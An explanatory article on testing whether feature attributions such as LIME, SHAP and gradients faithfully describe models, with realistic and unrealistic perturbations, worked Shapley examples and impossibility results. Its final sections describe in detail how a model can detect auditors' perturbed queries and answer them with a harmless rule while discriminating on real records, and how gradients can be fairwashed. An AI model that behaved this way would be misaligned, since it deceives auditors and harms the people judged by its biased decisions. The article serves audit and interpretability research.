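# Testing whether explanations of AI models are faithful, using realistic and unrealistic input changes

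## What an explanation claims and how a perturbation tests it

A machine learning model turns an input, such as a film review or a loan application, into an output, such as "positive" or "refuse". Most models now in use are neural networks, which have far too many parameters for anyone to find the reason for a particular output by inspecting them. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, such as a list of the words that mattered most. Such an explanation amounts to a causal claim. If a model rated a review positive because of the word "great", then removing "great" should change the rating, or at least weaken it. The standard test makes a deliberate change to the input, called a perturbation, and compares the new output with the one we would expect if the explanation were correct.

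A review with words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output on it may be weak evidence of how the model processes ordinary reviews.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led to the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. They imagine a system that colours the supposedly important parts of a text. It colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find coloured words more convincing than coloured punctuation, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the colouring has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.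 Confusing plausibility with faithfulness could do real harm in a courtroom, where a judge may assume that a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction shows how the model actually made it.

An explanation can also look absurd and be true. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either topic. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so one would expect the classifier to rely on it.

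Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they want faithfulness measured by degree instead of as a yes or no.

Three kinds of explanation recur in this work. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg note that when a text generator learns from explanations that people wrote, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. An account of an internal mechanism places the cause inside the network, for instance in a group of neurons that responds to negation. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch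 (2024) point out in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that a translation model may encode the grammatical structure of a sentence without using it to translate, so finding information inside a network is not enough to support such an account. A test therefore has to intervene on the network, for example by activation patching, which replaces some of its activations with values from another run.

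The simplest feature attribution method deletes one word at a time and records how much the model's confidence falls. This works badly for words that act together, like "not" and "good", so LIME and SHAP delete words in combination.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of a single input. Let x be a text and f(x) the model's probability for the label under study.

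1. LIME represents x as a list of ones, one for each word present.
2. It picks a number at random, draws about that many words from the text at random, and deletes the rest. The result is a shortened text z, with a matching list z′ that has a one for each kept word and a zero for each deleted word.
3. It runs the model on z and records f(z).
4. It gives z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a measure of distance between the two texts and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
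5. After many such queries (Ribeiro and colleagues report timings for 5,000) it fits a linear formula g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …, with one coefficient wᵢ per word. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of π(z)·[f(z) − g(z′)]² over all queries, and allows only a small fixed number of them to differ from zero.

The coefficients are the explanation. Because the number of kept words is random, roughly half of the queries contain less than half of the text. These queries have low weights, which limit their influence but do not remove it.

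Take an invented two-word review, "not good", and suppose that the weight halves with each deleted word:

| Words kept | Model's confidence in "positive" | LIME's weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not good | 0.1 | 1 |
| good | 0.9 | ½ |
| not | 0.3 | ½ |
| (nothing) | 0.5 | ¼ |

The best weighted fit gives "not" a coefficient of −0.6 and "good" a coefficient of exactly 0. LIME would therefore report that "good" made no difference, although on its own it raises the model's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9. No linear formula can match all four outputs, because the effect of "good" reverses when "not" comes before it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits, but this measurement uses the same altered texts as the fit, so it cannot show whether those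 texts were a sensible choice.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let v(S) stand for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known, so that v(∅) is the output with nothing known and v(1,2) the output with both of two features known. The Shapley value of each feature, written φ, is then:

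φ₁ = ½·[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(1,2) − v(2)]

φ₂ = ½·[v(2) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(1,2) − v(1)]

The first bracket measures what a feature adds when the other feature is absent, and the second measures what it adds when the other is present. Each bracket is multiplied by ½ because two features can be added in two orders. With M features, the general formula has a bracket for every set S that excludes the feature being scored, and multiplies it by |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)!/M!, where |S| is the number of features in S. For M = 2, both weights are ½.

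Using v from the table above, "good" receives ½·(0.9 − 0.5) + ½·(0.1 − 0.3) = 0.1, and "not" receives ½·(0.3 − 0.5) + ½·(0.1 − 0.9) = −0.5. Their sum, −0.4, equals the change in v from the empty input (0.5) to the full one (0.1). LIME gave 0 and −0.6 from the same four answers. The results differ only because of the weights, and Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when a particular set of weights replaces its distance weights.

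They also prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the numbers add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This does not prove that the attributions are faithful, because the proof takes v as given, and somebody has to decide what the model's output "without" a feature means. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so something has to replace its value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare the usual choices. One can use values from a reference set regardless of the remaining features, or use only values that tend to occur alongside them. The two methods give the same Shapley values for the same model and input only when the features are statistically independent. Common implementations ignore the remaining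 features, which takes less computation.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Once a method has highlighted some words, two scores in wide use test the choice. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed them in their current form. Let ŷ be the label that the model predicts on the full text x, let e be the highlighted words alone, and let x∖e be the text with those words removed. Writing f(ŷ | ·) for the model's confidence in ŷ:

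sufficiency = f(ŷ | e) − f(ŷ | x)

comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x∖e)

Higher is better for both. If the prediction depends on the highlighted words, the model's confidence should stay high when it is given only those words and fall when they are removed.

Papers differ on the sign of sufficiency, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check it first. The form above is from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023). DeYoung and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so that lower is better, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) does the same. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses DeYoung and colleagues' difference, like the form above, and bounds the score between 0 and 1.

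Hsia and colleagues illustrate comprehensiveness with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model's confidence in "positive" is 0.7 on the whole review and 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. It could be at most 0.7, if the confidence fell to zero. Sufficiency on the same review could be at most 0.3, since confidence cannot rise above 1.

On real film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found a comprehensiveness of 0.187 for words that LIME picked and 0.058 for words picked at random. The sufficiency scores, with their sign reversed, were −0.093 and −0.330. LIME scores better on both, so its rankings clearly carry some information about the model. But each score is an average over several cuts, the smallest being the top 1% of the text. The reviews average 774 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the sufficiency test at the 1% cut left the model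 with only about eight tokens.

### Realistic and unrealistic inputs

A data distribution assigns a probability to each possible input, and training data are a sample from one. An input is in-distribution, or realistic, if it resembles the model's training data and the inputs it receives in use, and off-distribution, or unrealistic, if it does not. Hase and colleagues consider only whether the input comes from the distribution used in training, including any later fine-tuning. How realistic an input is can be a matter of degree. Suppose a method highlights "like", "acting" and "great" in the review above. The sufficiency test then gives the model "like acting great", and the comprehensiveness test gives it "I this movie. The is." The first input is more realistic because people do post three-word reviews, though seldom that one, whereas nobody posts text like the second.

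A model returns an answer even when the input is unrealistic, but its training data does not determine that answer. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's average error on the training examples is low. Two settings of the parameters that give the same answers on every realistic input have the same error, however differently they behave on unrealistic ones.

Suppose that in a table of personal records, everyone over 65 has retired and nobody younger has. A model that grants a discount to people over 65 and a model that grants it to retired people agree on every real record. If we copy "retired" from another row into a nine-year-old's record, the models disagree, and no training example covers such a case. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) describe how common importance measures create such records when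 they shuffle a column, such as retired children or people who finished school before they were born. They count SHAP among the methods with this problem. In a small demonstration, they use two features with a correlation of 0.95, so the real points lie in a narrow band along a diagonal. Shuffling one feature scatters points into the empty corners on either side, where the model can only extrapolate.

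Text has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Hase and colleagues imagine a model that classifies the sentiment of single words, and an explanation method that removes a word by replacing it with a blank placeholder. Every explanation then compares the model's answer on a real word with its answer on the placeholder, which never occurred in training. The answer on the placeholder depends mostly on the model's design, its random starting values and its training settings.

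An earlier objection to such tests was that nobody can tell whether a drop in confidence comes from the lost information or from the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues think this is the wrong objection, because for one fixed model, replacing the features is clearly what changed the output. They object instead that people treat an attribution as evidence of what the model has learned, when part of the number comes from a random seed. Their argument seems stronger because it still applies when the test measures the model's response perfectly. Strange inputs also make cheating possible. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated that a model that can recognise perturbed inputs can behave differently on them.

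*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) shows how odd a model's answers can get. The researchers repeatedly deleted the least important word of a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They gave one model a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same correct answer when only the word "did" remained of the question, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across that dataset, the questions shrank to 2.27 words on average. People scored about 81 out of 100 on the original questions and about 32 on the shortened ones. These models were small by present standards, and the exact figures will not carry over to current ones.

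Experiments that trained models on such fragments are better evidence that ordinary data do not determine this behaviour. Feng and colleagues trained models to be unsure on the shortened inputs, and accuracy on normal inputs changed by less than one percentage point on all three tasks. Hase and colleagues did nearly the opposite. They trained models to keep the original label on texts with most of the words removed, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The tasks and models differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it would be hard to tell from a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs which of the two trainings it had received.

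## Choosing the causal question before choosing the inputs

Whether an unrealistic input is good evidence depends on the question. The record of a retired nine-year-old can show a programmer whether a loan model uses the "retired" column at all, but a regulator would learn little from it about how the model treats real applicants. Researchers therefore need to choose the question before the inputs, and state it as a claim that an experiment could contradict.

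### From an explanation to a prediction

The explanation "The model rated this review positive because of the word 'great'" doesn't specify what to change, what to measure or which inputs to use. A testable version is "If we replace 'great' with 'long' in film reviews that contain it, the model's confidence in 'positive' will fall by at least 0.1 on average." Each of these choices can alter the result. If a review also praises the acting and the music, replacing one word may lower the confidence without changing the label. Deleting the word instead of replacing it breaks the grammar, which may itself affect the model's output. An average over many reviews can hide individual reviews where the word made no difference.

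*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) takes two terms from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly, here the average fall in confidence. The intervention class is the set of changes under consideration, here the replacement of one word. The paper concerns claims about the inside of language models, where different papers use words like "feature" and "mechanism" for different estimands, which makes their results hard to compare.

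### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort such questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. An associational question asks whether A goes along with B. An interventional question asks whether changing A changes B. A counterfactual question asks whether, in one particular case, B would have been different if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung.

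Their running example is refusal. Language models refuse many harmful requests, but users sometimes get around this with a specially worded prompt called a jailbreak. Let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let h be the model's activations at one layer.

On the associational rung, we collect prompts and check whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), meaning that knowing h helps predict whether the model refuses. If it does, we can say that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else, such as a mention of weapons, that affects both h and the refusal.

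An intervention replaces h with a fixed value h̃ and leaves the rest of the computation alone. Pearl writes this as do(h := h̃). If p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y), then intervening at this layer changes how often the model refuses, under the conditions of the test. Other parts of the network might have the same effect, so the result does not identify a unique refusal mechanism. It also does not show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks.

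A counterfactual question asks which h̃ would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. The answer applies only to that run of the model. Extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, an account of which variables cause which.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without controlled data. Claims about changes to an input seem easier to verify. Anyone with access to a model can run it on an input, then run it again with the same random seed and one thing in the input changed, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The hard part is deciding what else should change. If we ask whether an applicant would have received a loan had she been retired, we have to decide whether she would also be older.

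In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. They assigned rungs to claims partly by verb, counting "encodes" as a strong claim, and they concede that such verbs may just be habit in the field. Developers' published statements about their models can be graded in the same way.

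### A model with two identical features

The choice between realistic and unrealistic inputs depends on what should happen to the other features when we change or remove one, which the ladder does not specify. For example, suppose two features are always equal, both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns the first feature. We want Shapley values for the input (1, 1).

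Because the features are correlated, the two usual ways of filling in an unknown feature give different results. One draws values without regard to the known feature, which breaks the correlation and gives marginal Shapley values. The other draws only values that occur alongside the known feature, which preserves the correlation and gives conditional Shapley values.

| Features known | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation respected |
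| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one row, where we know only that the second feature is 1. If we break the correlation, the first feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5. If we keep it, the first feature must also be 1, so the output is 1.

With the correlation broken, the Shapley formula gives:

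φ₁ = ½·(1 − 0.5) + ½·(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½·(0.5 − 0.5) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0

With the correlation respected, it gives:

φ₁ = ½·(1 − 0.5) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0.25

φ₂ = ½·(1 − 0.5) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0.25

The marginal values, 0.5 and 0, correctly describe the function, which never uses the second feature. But we had to run the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur, to get them. The conditional values use only real inputs, but they give the second feature half of the credit.

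Any model that is correct on the real inputs returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Let a be its output at (0, 1) and b its output at (1, 0). The marginal values at (1, 1) are then φ₁ = (1 + b − a)/4 and φ₂ = (1 + a − b)/4. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, φ₁ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending entirely on the model's outputs at two inputs that no training example covers. The conditional values are both 0.25 for every such model.

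### The case for breaking correlations

The example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which defends marginal values on causal grounds. The paper distinguishes the features of a real person or object from the numbers entered into the program. Age may influence retirement in the world, but inside the computer only the entered numbers affect the output, and setting one by hand does not change the others. The others should therefore keep their ordinary distribution, p(x₂), rather than the distribution p(x₂ | x₁) that they have among people who share the value x₁. With p(x₂ | x₁), a change in the output may come from x₂ even though we meant to measure the effect of x₁.

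Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should be defined with marginal averages instead, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve it by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

Their experiments add less than their argument. They used linear models and defined the correct attribution of feature j as its coefficient times xⱼ minus its average, that is, coefficient × (xⱼ − average). Marginal values came closer to this than conditional values did, both on simulated data and on data from smartphone sensors. But for a linear model this attribution equals the marginal Shapley value, so marginal values were almost certain to come closer. Linear models also extrapolate in a straight line, so evaluating them on impossible inputs does little harm.

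Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give practical reasons for distrusting conditional Shapley values. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley values were also nonzero for the other seven. In a fairness audit, such an error could lead people to believe that a model uses a feature it does not use.

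Conditional values also give unreliable attributions when data are sparse. Suppose a patient shares no exact feature value with any other patient in the data. Conditioning on any one feature then leaves only that patient, so the first feature conditioned on receives all the attribution. Averaging over all possible orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data would have this effect for every patient. One can condition on similar values instead of identical ones, but then the attributions depend on how similar the values have to be.

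Sundararajan and Najmi propose replacing missing features with the values of one reference input, which the analyst picks to suit the purpose. For example, a rejected loan applicant cannot become younger, so the analyst can pick a reference of the same age. Age then receives no credit, and the explanation attributes the decision entirely to things the applicant could change. This method can also produce unrealistic inputs, as Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge for images, where it mixes pixels from the photograph with black ones.

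### The case for staying on the data

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that two models that behave identically on all real data should receive the same explanation. Conditional Shapley values guarantee this, unlike marginal ones.

To show why the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values matters, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. If the old network was biased against women, the new one was probably biased almost as much, and an auditor who relied on marginal values would miss it. Zero may still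 be the right answer if we only want to know whether the new network responds when we edit the sex column alone. Frye and colleagues call this the difference between a model's dependence on the information in a feature and its algebraic dependence on the feature.

In another experiment, the correct explanation was known in advance. Each artificial data point had 20 features, all noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. An outlier detector found these points with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five largest attributions to those five features. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values failed more because computing them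 combined features from different points, which created new outliers that the detector reacted to. This is strong evidence about outlier detectors, but they are an extreme case because their purpose is to react to unusual inputs.

Frye and colleagues also prove that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional values come to depend only on how well each feature predicts the label. They checked this on survey data about drug use, where the conditional values of one model agreed with the results of retraining on every subset of ten features, 1,024 models in all. This result could count against conditional values, because two perfectly accurate models would have the same values even if they worked in completely different ways. That suits someone studying the data, but it is not much help in finding a fault in one of the models.

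### Problems on both sides

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They make the familiar objection to marginal values, that the model has to extrapolate to impossible records.

Conditional values avoid such records but are hard to compute. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets to condition on, so someone has to estimate the distributions with a second model, whose errors end up in the explanation. The result also depends on which columns we count. In the example with two identical features, the first feature receives 0.25. If we add a third identical column, which the model also ignores, each column receives about 0.17. If we leave out both ignored columns, the first feature receives 0.5. These values differ even though the model has not changed in any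 way that matters. Kumar and colleagues show the same effect for a general model with a duplicated feature, and note that it could lead two fairness audits of the same model to produce different numbers.

One possible fix is to give the credit to whichever feature causes the others. This would solve the duplication problem, but the attributions would then depend heavily on what the analyst already believes about causes.

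Much of this dispute comes from the two sides asking different questions. Marginal values describe what happens when somebody edits one entry and leaves the others alone, which is an intervention on the model's input. Conditional values describe what we learn about the output from knowing a feature's value, which is an association. An auditor can be looking for an association, for example if a lender's model uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Using it is a mistake only if someone then claims that changing the feature would change the decision.

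### What attributions cannot tell us about changes

Marginal values generally do not show how changing a feature would affect the output, because they compare an input with a whole population, whereas people often want to know about a small change to the input itself. Suppose a model has one feature, x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an applicant has x = 0. Because there is only one feature, its Shapley value is the output for this applicant minus the average output, which is 0 for each of the models f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0. Yet raising x a little increases the output of the first model, lowers that of the second and leaves the third unchanged.

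Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where the average runs over some reference data.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone.

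SHAP in its usual marginal form has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a line from a reference input to the actual one.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be continuous, with room to move by some distance δ in both directions, and some of the reference data must lie beyond that range. Second, for any behaviour the user wants to detect within the range, the class of models must contain the functions that behave this way there and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, satisfy the second assumption.

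For any two behaviours near x, say "rises" and "falls", and any number φ, the class contains a rising model and a falling model that both give the feature an attribution of exactly φ. The proof keeps the function unchanged near x and adjusts it further away until the attribution equals φ. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot distinguish the two models. If a rule for reading attributions is right with probability at least s on every rising model and at least t on every falling one, then s + t cannot exceed 1, a total that flipping a coin also achieves.

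This worst-case result does not show how often attributions mislead people in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and suitable reference data, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 is wrong for between 25% and 50% of models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved single features by up to 10% of their range, and tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect or whether it would be sizeable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. These tests hold the other features fixed, so some inputs may be unrealistic too, though the changes are small.

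Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient detects whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Conditional Shapley values also fall outside the theorem, because they do not satisfy linearity. In the example with two identical features, linearity would require the second feature to receive 0, but it receives 0.25. Falling outside the theorem is no advantage here, because conditional values cannot distinguish a model that returns the first feature from one that returns the second.

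The practical danger is reading a small attribution as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. They advise stating the question exactly and then running the model on many changed inputs. This always works if the model's output cannot jump too abruptly, but it can take many runs. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

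Another option is to score groups of features instead of individual ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score whole groups. In the example with two identical features, the marginal and conditional values each add up to 0.5, so they agree on the pair. However, a group score does not show which of the two features the model uses.

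### Which question suits which purpose

A workable rule is to write down the claim the test should support, then test only on the kind of input that claim is about.

Someone debugging a model usually wants to establish that the model responds to a particular feature. The right test changes that feature alone, and impossible inputs are acceptable because the claim is about the function the model computes. Marginal values suit this purpose when scores are needed for many features. The claim that training taught the model to use the feature needs more evidence. Repeating the test on models trained with different random seeds would help, since behaviour on impossible inputs may vary between them.

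An audit of a model's decisions often involves two such claims. Testing "The model does not use the applicant's sex" calls for changing only the sex column. Testing "The model's decisions do not depend on sex through other columns" calls for real records with their correlations intact, along with either conditional values or a direct comparison of decisions for men and women. The census experiment shows that a model can pass the first test and still make nearly the same decisions as before. A rejected applicant who asks what would have led to approval is asking a counterfactual question about one person. Answering it involves rerunning the model on that person's record after changing the feature in question and whatever would realistically change with it, then reporting those changes.

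To predict how a model will behave in use, the test inputs should come from the conditions of use, with features varying together as they do there. Running the model on these inputs and recording its outputs answers the question directly, while attributions can at most suggest which changes to try. But correlations in the training data may not hold in use. Suppose the two identical features are readings from two sensors, and one sensor fails. The input (0, 1) then becomes ordinary, and it matters which of the two features the model returns.

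## How a model can pass a test made of unrealistic inputs

Ordinary training does little to determine how a model answers impossible records, so a developer with something to hide can choose those answers without changing the answers to real records. An auditor who queries the model mostly with impossible records will then mostly see the answers the developer chose. Slack and colleagues built models that exploit this and called the technique scaffolding.

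### How a scaffolded model works

Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory model to decide on bail, parole or loans. A regulator can send the model any record and see its output, but cannot look inside it. The regulator runs LIME or SHAP and will not approve the model if race or gender appears to affect the output.

The company combines a biased rule f with a harmless rule ψ, which ignores race and gender. A detector guesses whether each incoming record is real or comes from an explanation method:

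e(x) = f(x) if the detector takes x for a real record

e(x) = ψ(x) if the detector takes x for an artificial record

Real people get the biased decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless rule. Building the detector takes three steps:

1. Collect some real records and perturb copies of them the way the explanation method would. LIME adds random noise to every value in a table instead of deleting words. SHAP replaces a random subset of the values with those of a typical record.
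2. Label the originals "real" and the copies "artificial".
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

LIME's copies are easy to spot. If a column in the original data contains only zeros and ones, a value of 0.37 shows that a record is a copy. Even when Slack and colleagues reduced the records to two dimensions and plotted them, the copies formed a visibly different pattern from the originals.

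The experiments used three datasets, each with a biased rule that relied on a single column. COMPAS contains 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and the biased rule labeled defendants high-risk if they were African American and low-risk otherwise. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, and the rule predicted violent crime from the white share of the population. German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants, and the rule classified them by gender. The harmless rule also used one column, the decoy. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoy was an invented column of random values. For German Credit, it was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

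LIME and SHAP correctly ranked the sensitive column first when they explained the biased rules without a scaffold. The table shows the results with the scaffold, on the 10% of records that Slack and colleagues had kept out of training.

| Dataset | LIME ranked the decoy first | SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive column first | Model built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
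| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and its coefficient for the decoy went from 0.0 to 0.42. A regulator who saw only the second explanation would conclude that race played no part in the decision, although the decision depended only on race. The German Credit percentages come from only about 100 applicants, but the overall result does not depend on a few cases.

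Slack and colleagues varied how fast LIME's query weights fall with distance from the original record, and the attack worked equally well at every setting they tried. This is unsurprising because reweighting the queries cannot recover the biased rule if the harmless rule answered nearly all of them.

### Why SHAP is harder to fool

SHAP values have to add up to the model's output on the real record minus its average output. The model gives the real record the biased answer, so some of the bias has to appear in the explanation.

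Suppose a model has ten features and a perfect detector. For one defendant the biased rule outputs 1, and the harmless rule would output 0. The harmless rule's average output is 0.5. Whenever SHAP treats at least one feature as unknown, the record is artificial and the harmless rule answers:

| Features known | Model's expected output |
| --- | --- |
| decoy unknown | 0.5 |
| decoy known, something else unknown | 0 |
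| everything known | 1 |

If the harmless rule also determined the output when all ten features are known, the decoy would receive −0.5 and every other feature 0. The biased rule raises that output from 0 to 1. This extra 1 appears only when all ten features are present, so the Shapley formula splits it equally, adding 0.1 to each feature's value. Race therefore receives 0.1, the same as each of the eight columns that neither rule uses, so the explanation doesn't single it out. The decoy receives −0.4, and the ten values add up to 0.5, as they must. If the two rules give the same output for a defendant, race receives 0.

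Slack and colleagues also tried a harmless rule that uses two decoys and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. SHAP then ranked the sensitive column first more often, and the attack succeeded on only 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of Communities and Crime records. They attribute this to the same adding-up requirement, which spreads the credit over several features when no single one explains the output. In the example above, each of two decoys would receive −0.15 instead of −0.4, which is close enough in size to race's 0.1 that a few errors by the detector could rank race first.

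### Detector errors and the cost of the disguise

Slack and colleagues measured the detector with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged records that are artificial with the share of artificial records that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They built many detectors of different quality for COMPAS. LIME kept identifying race until the F1 score was fairly high, but above 0.8 the attack almost always worked. The attack began to work on SHAP at about 0.45, but its effect grew more gradually, and it hid race completely only when the detector was very accurate.

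SHAP's artificial records are harder to detect because each one keeps some of the real values. The detector therefore mistakes some artificial records for real ones and some real records for artificial ones, so some real people get the harmless rule's decision. The models built to fool LIME matched the biased rule's decision on every held-out record, but those built to fool SHAP matched it on only 75% to 91% (last column of the first table).

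The harmless rule is applied to more real cases than the disagreement rate suggests. In Communities and Crime, the decoy feature is random, so the harmless rule agrees with the biased rule half the time by chance. If the full model disagrees with the biased rule on 25% of real communities, it must be applying the harmless rule to about half of them. A company using this model to discriminate would give up much of the discrimination in order to hide it.

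An auditor can't rely on the attack making a model depart from the biased rule on real records, however. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) repeated the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* with slightly different settings. Their models built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule on 97% to 99% of real records in Communities and Crime, 91% to 93% in COMPAS and 83% in German Credit.

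Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Running both methods should therefore catch a developer who prepared for only one, but a developer could presumably train the detector on queries from both methods.

These models are extreme, since each decides by a single column, and none of the experiments involved a model in actual use. They still show that a model can rely on race even when its LIME or SHAP score for race is low. The bias still shows in decisions on real records, where a realistic test would detect it. Because a model can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, it can also raise its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without a better explanation.

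### Gradients can leave the data too

LIME and SHAP query a model at some distance from the real record. Gradient-based methods measure the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes, so they involve only the smallest possible steps away from a real input. Even so, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that a developer can change these explanations almost at will without changing the model's behaviour on real data.

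They start with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income:

score = 0.9·gender + 0.1·income

The gradient is 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, which reveals the discrimination. Now the bank adds a column for taxes paid. If everyone pays a flat rate of 40%, then 0.4·income − taxes equals zero for every applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision:

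score = 0.9·gender + 400.1·income − 1,000·taxes

The gradient for gender is still 0.9, but those for income and taxes are now 400.1 and −1,000, so gender looks negligible. The explanation correctly describes what would happen if someone changed income and left taxes alone, but no two real applicants differ in that way.

Anders and colleagues admit that the example is oversimplified. Real tax rates vary, and if an applicant's taxes were off by 0.01, the score would move by 10, far more than gender can move it. The trick works only if a relationship between inputs holds exactly or almost exactly. A bank could create such a relationship by listing the same income per month and per year.

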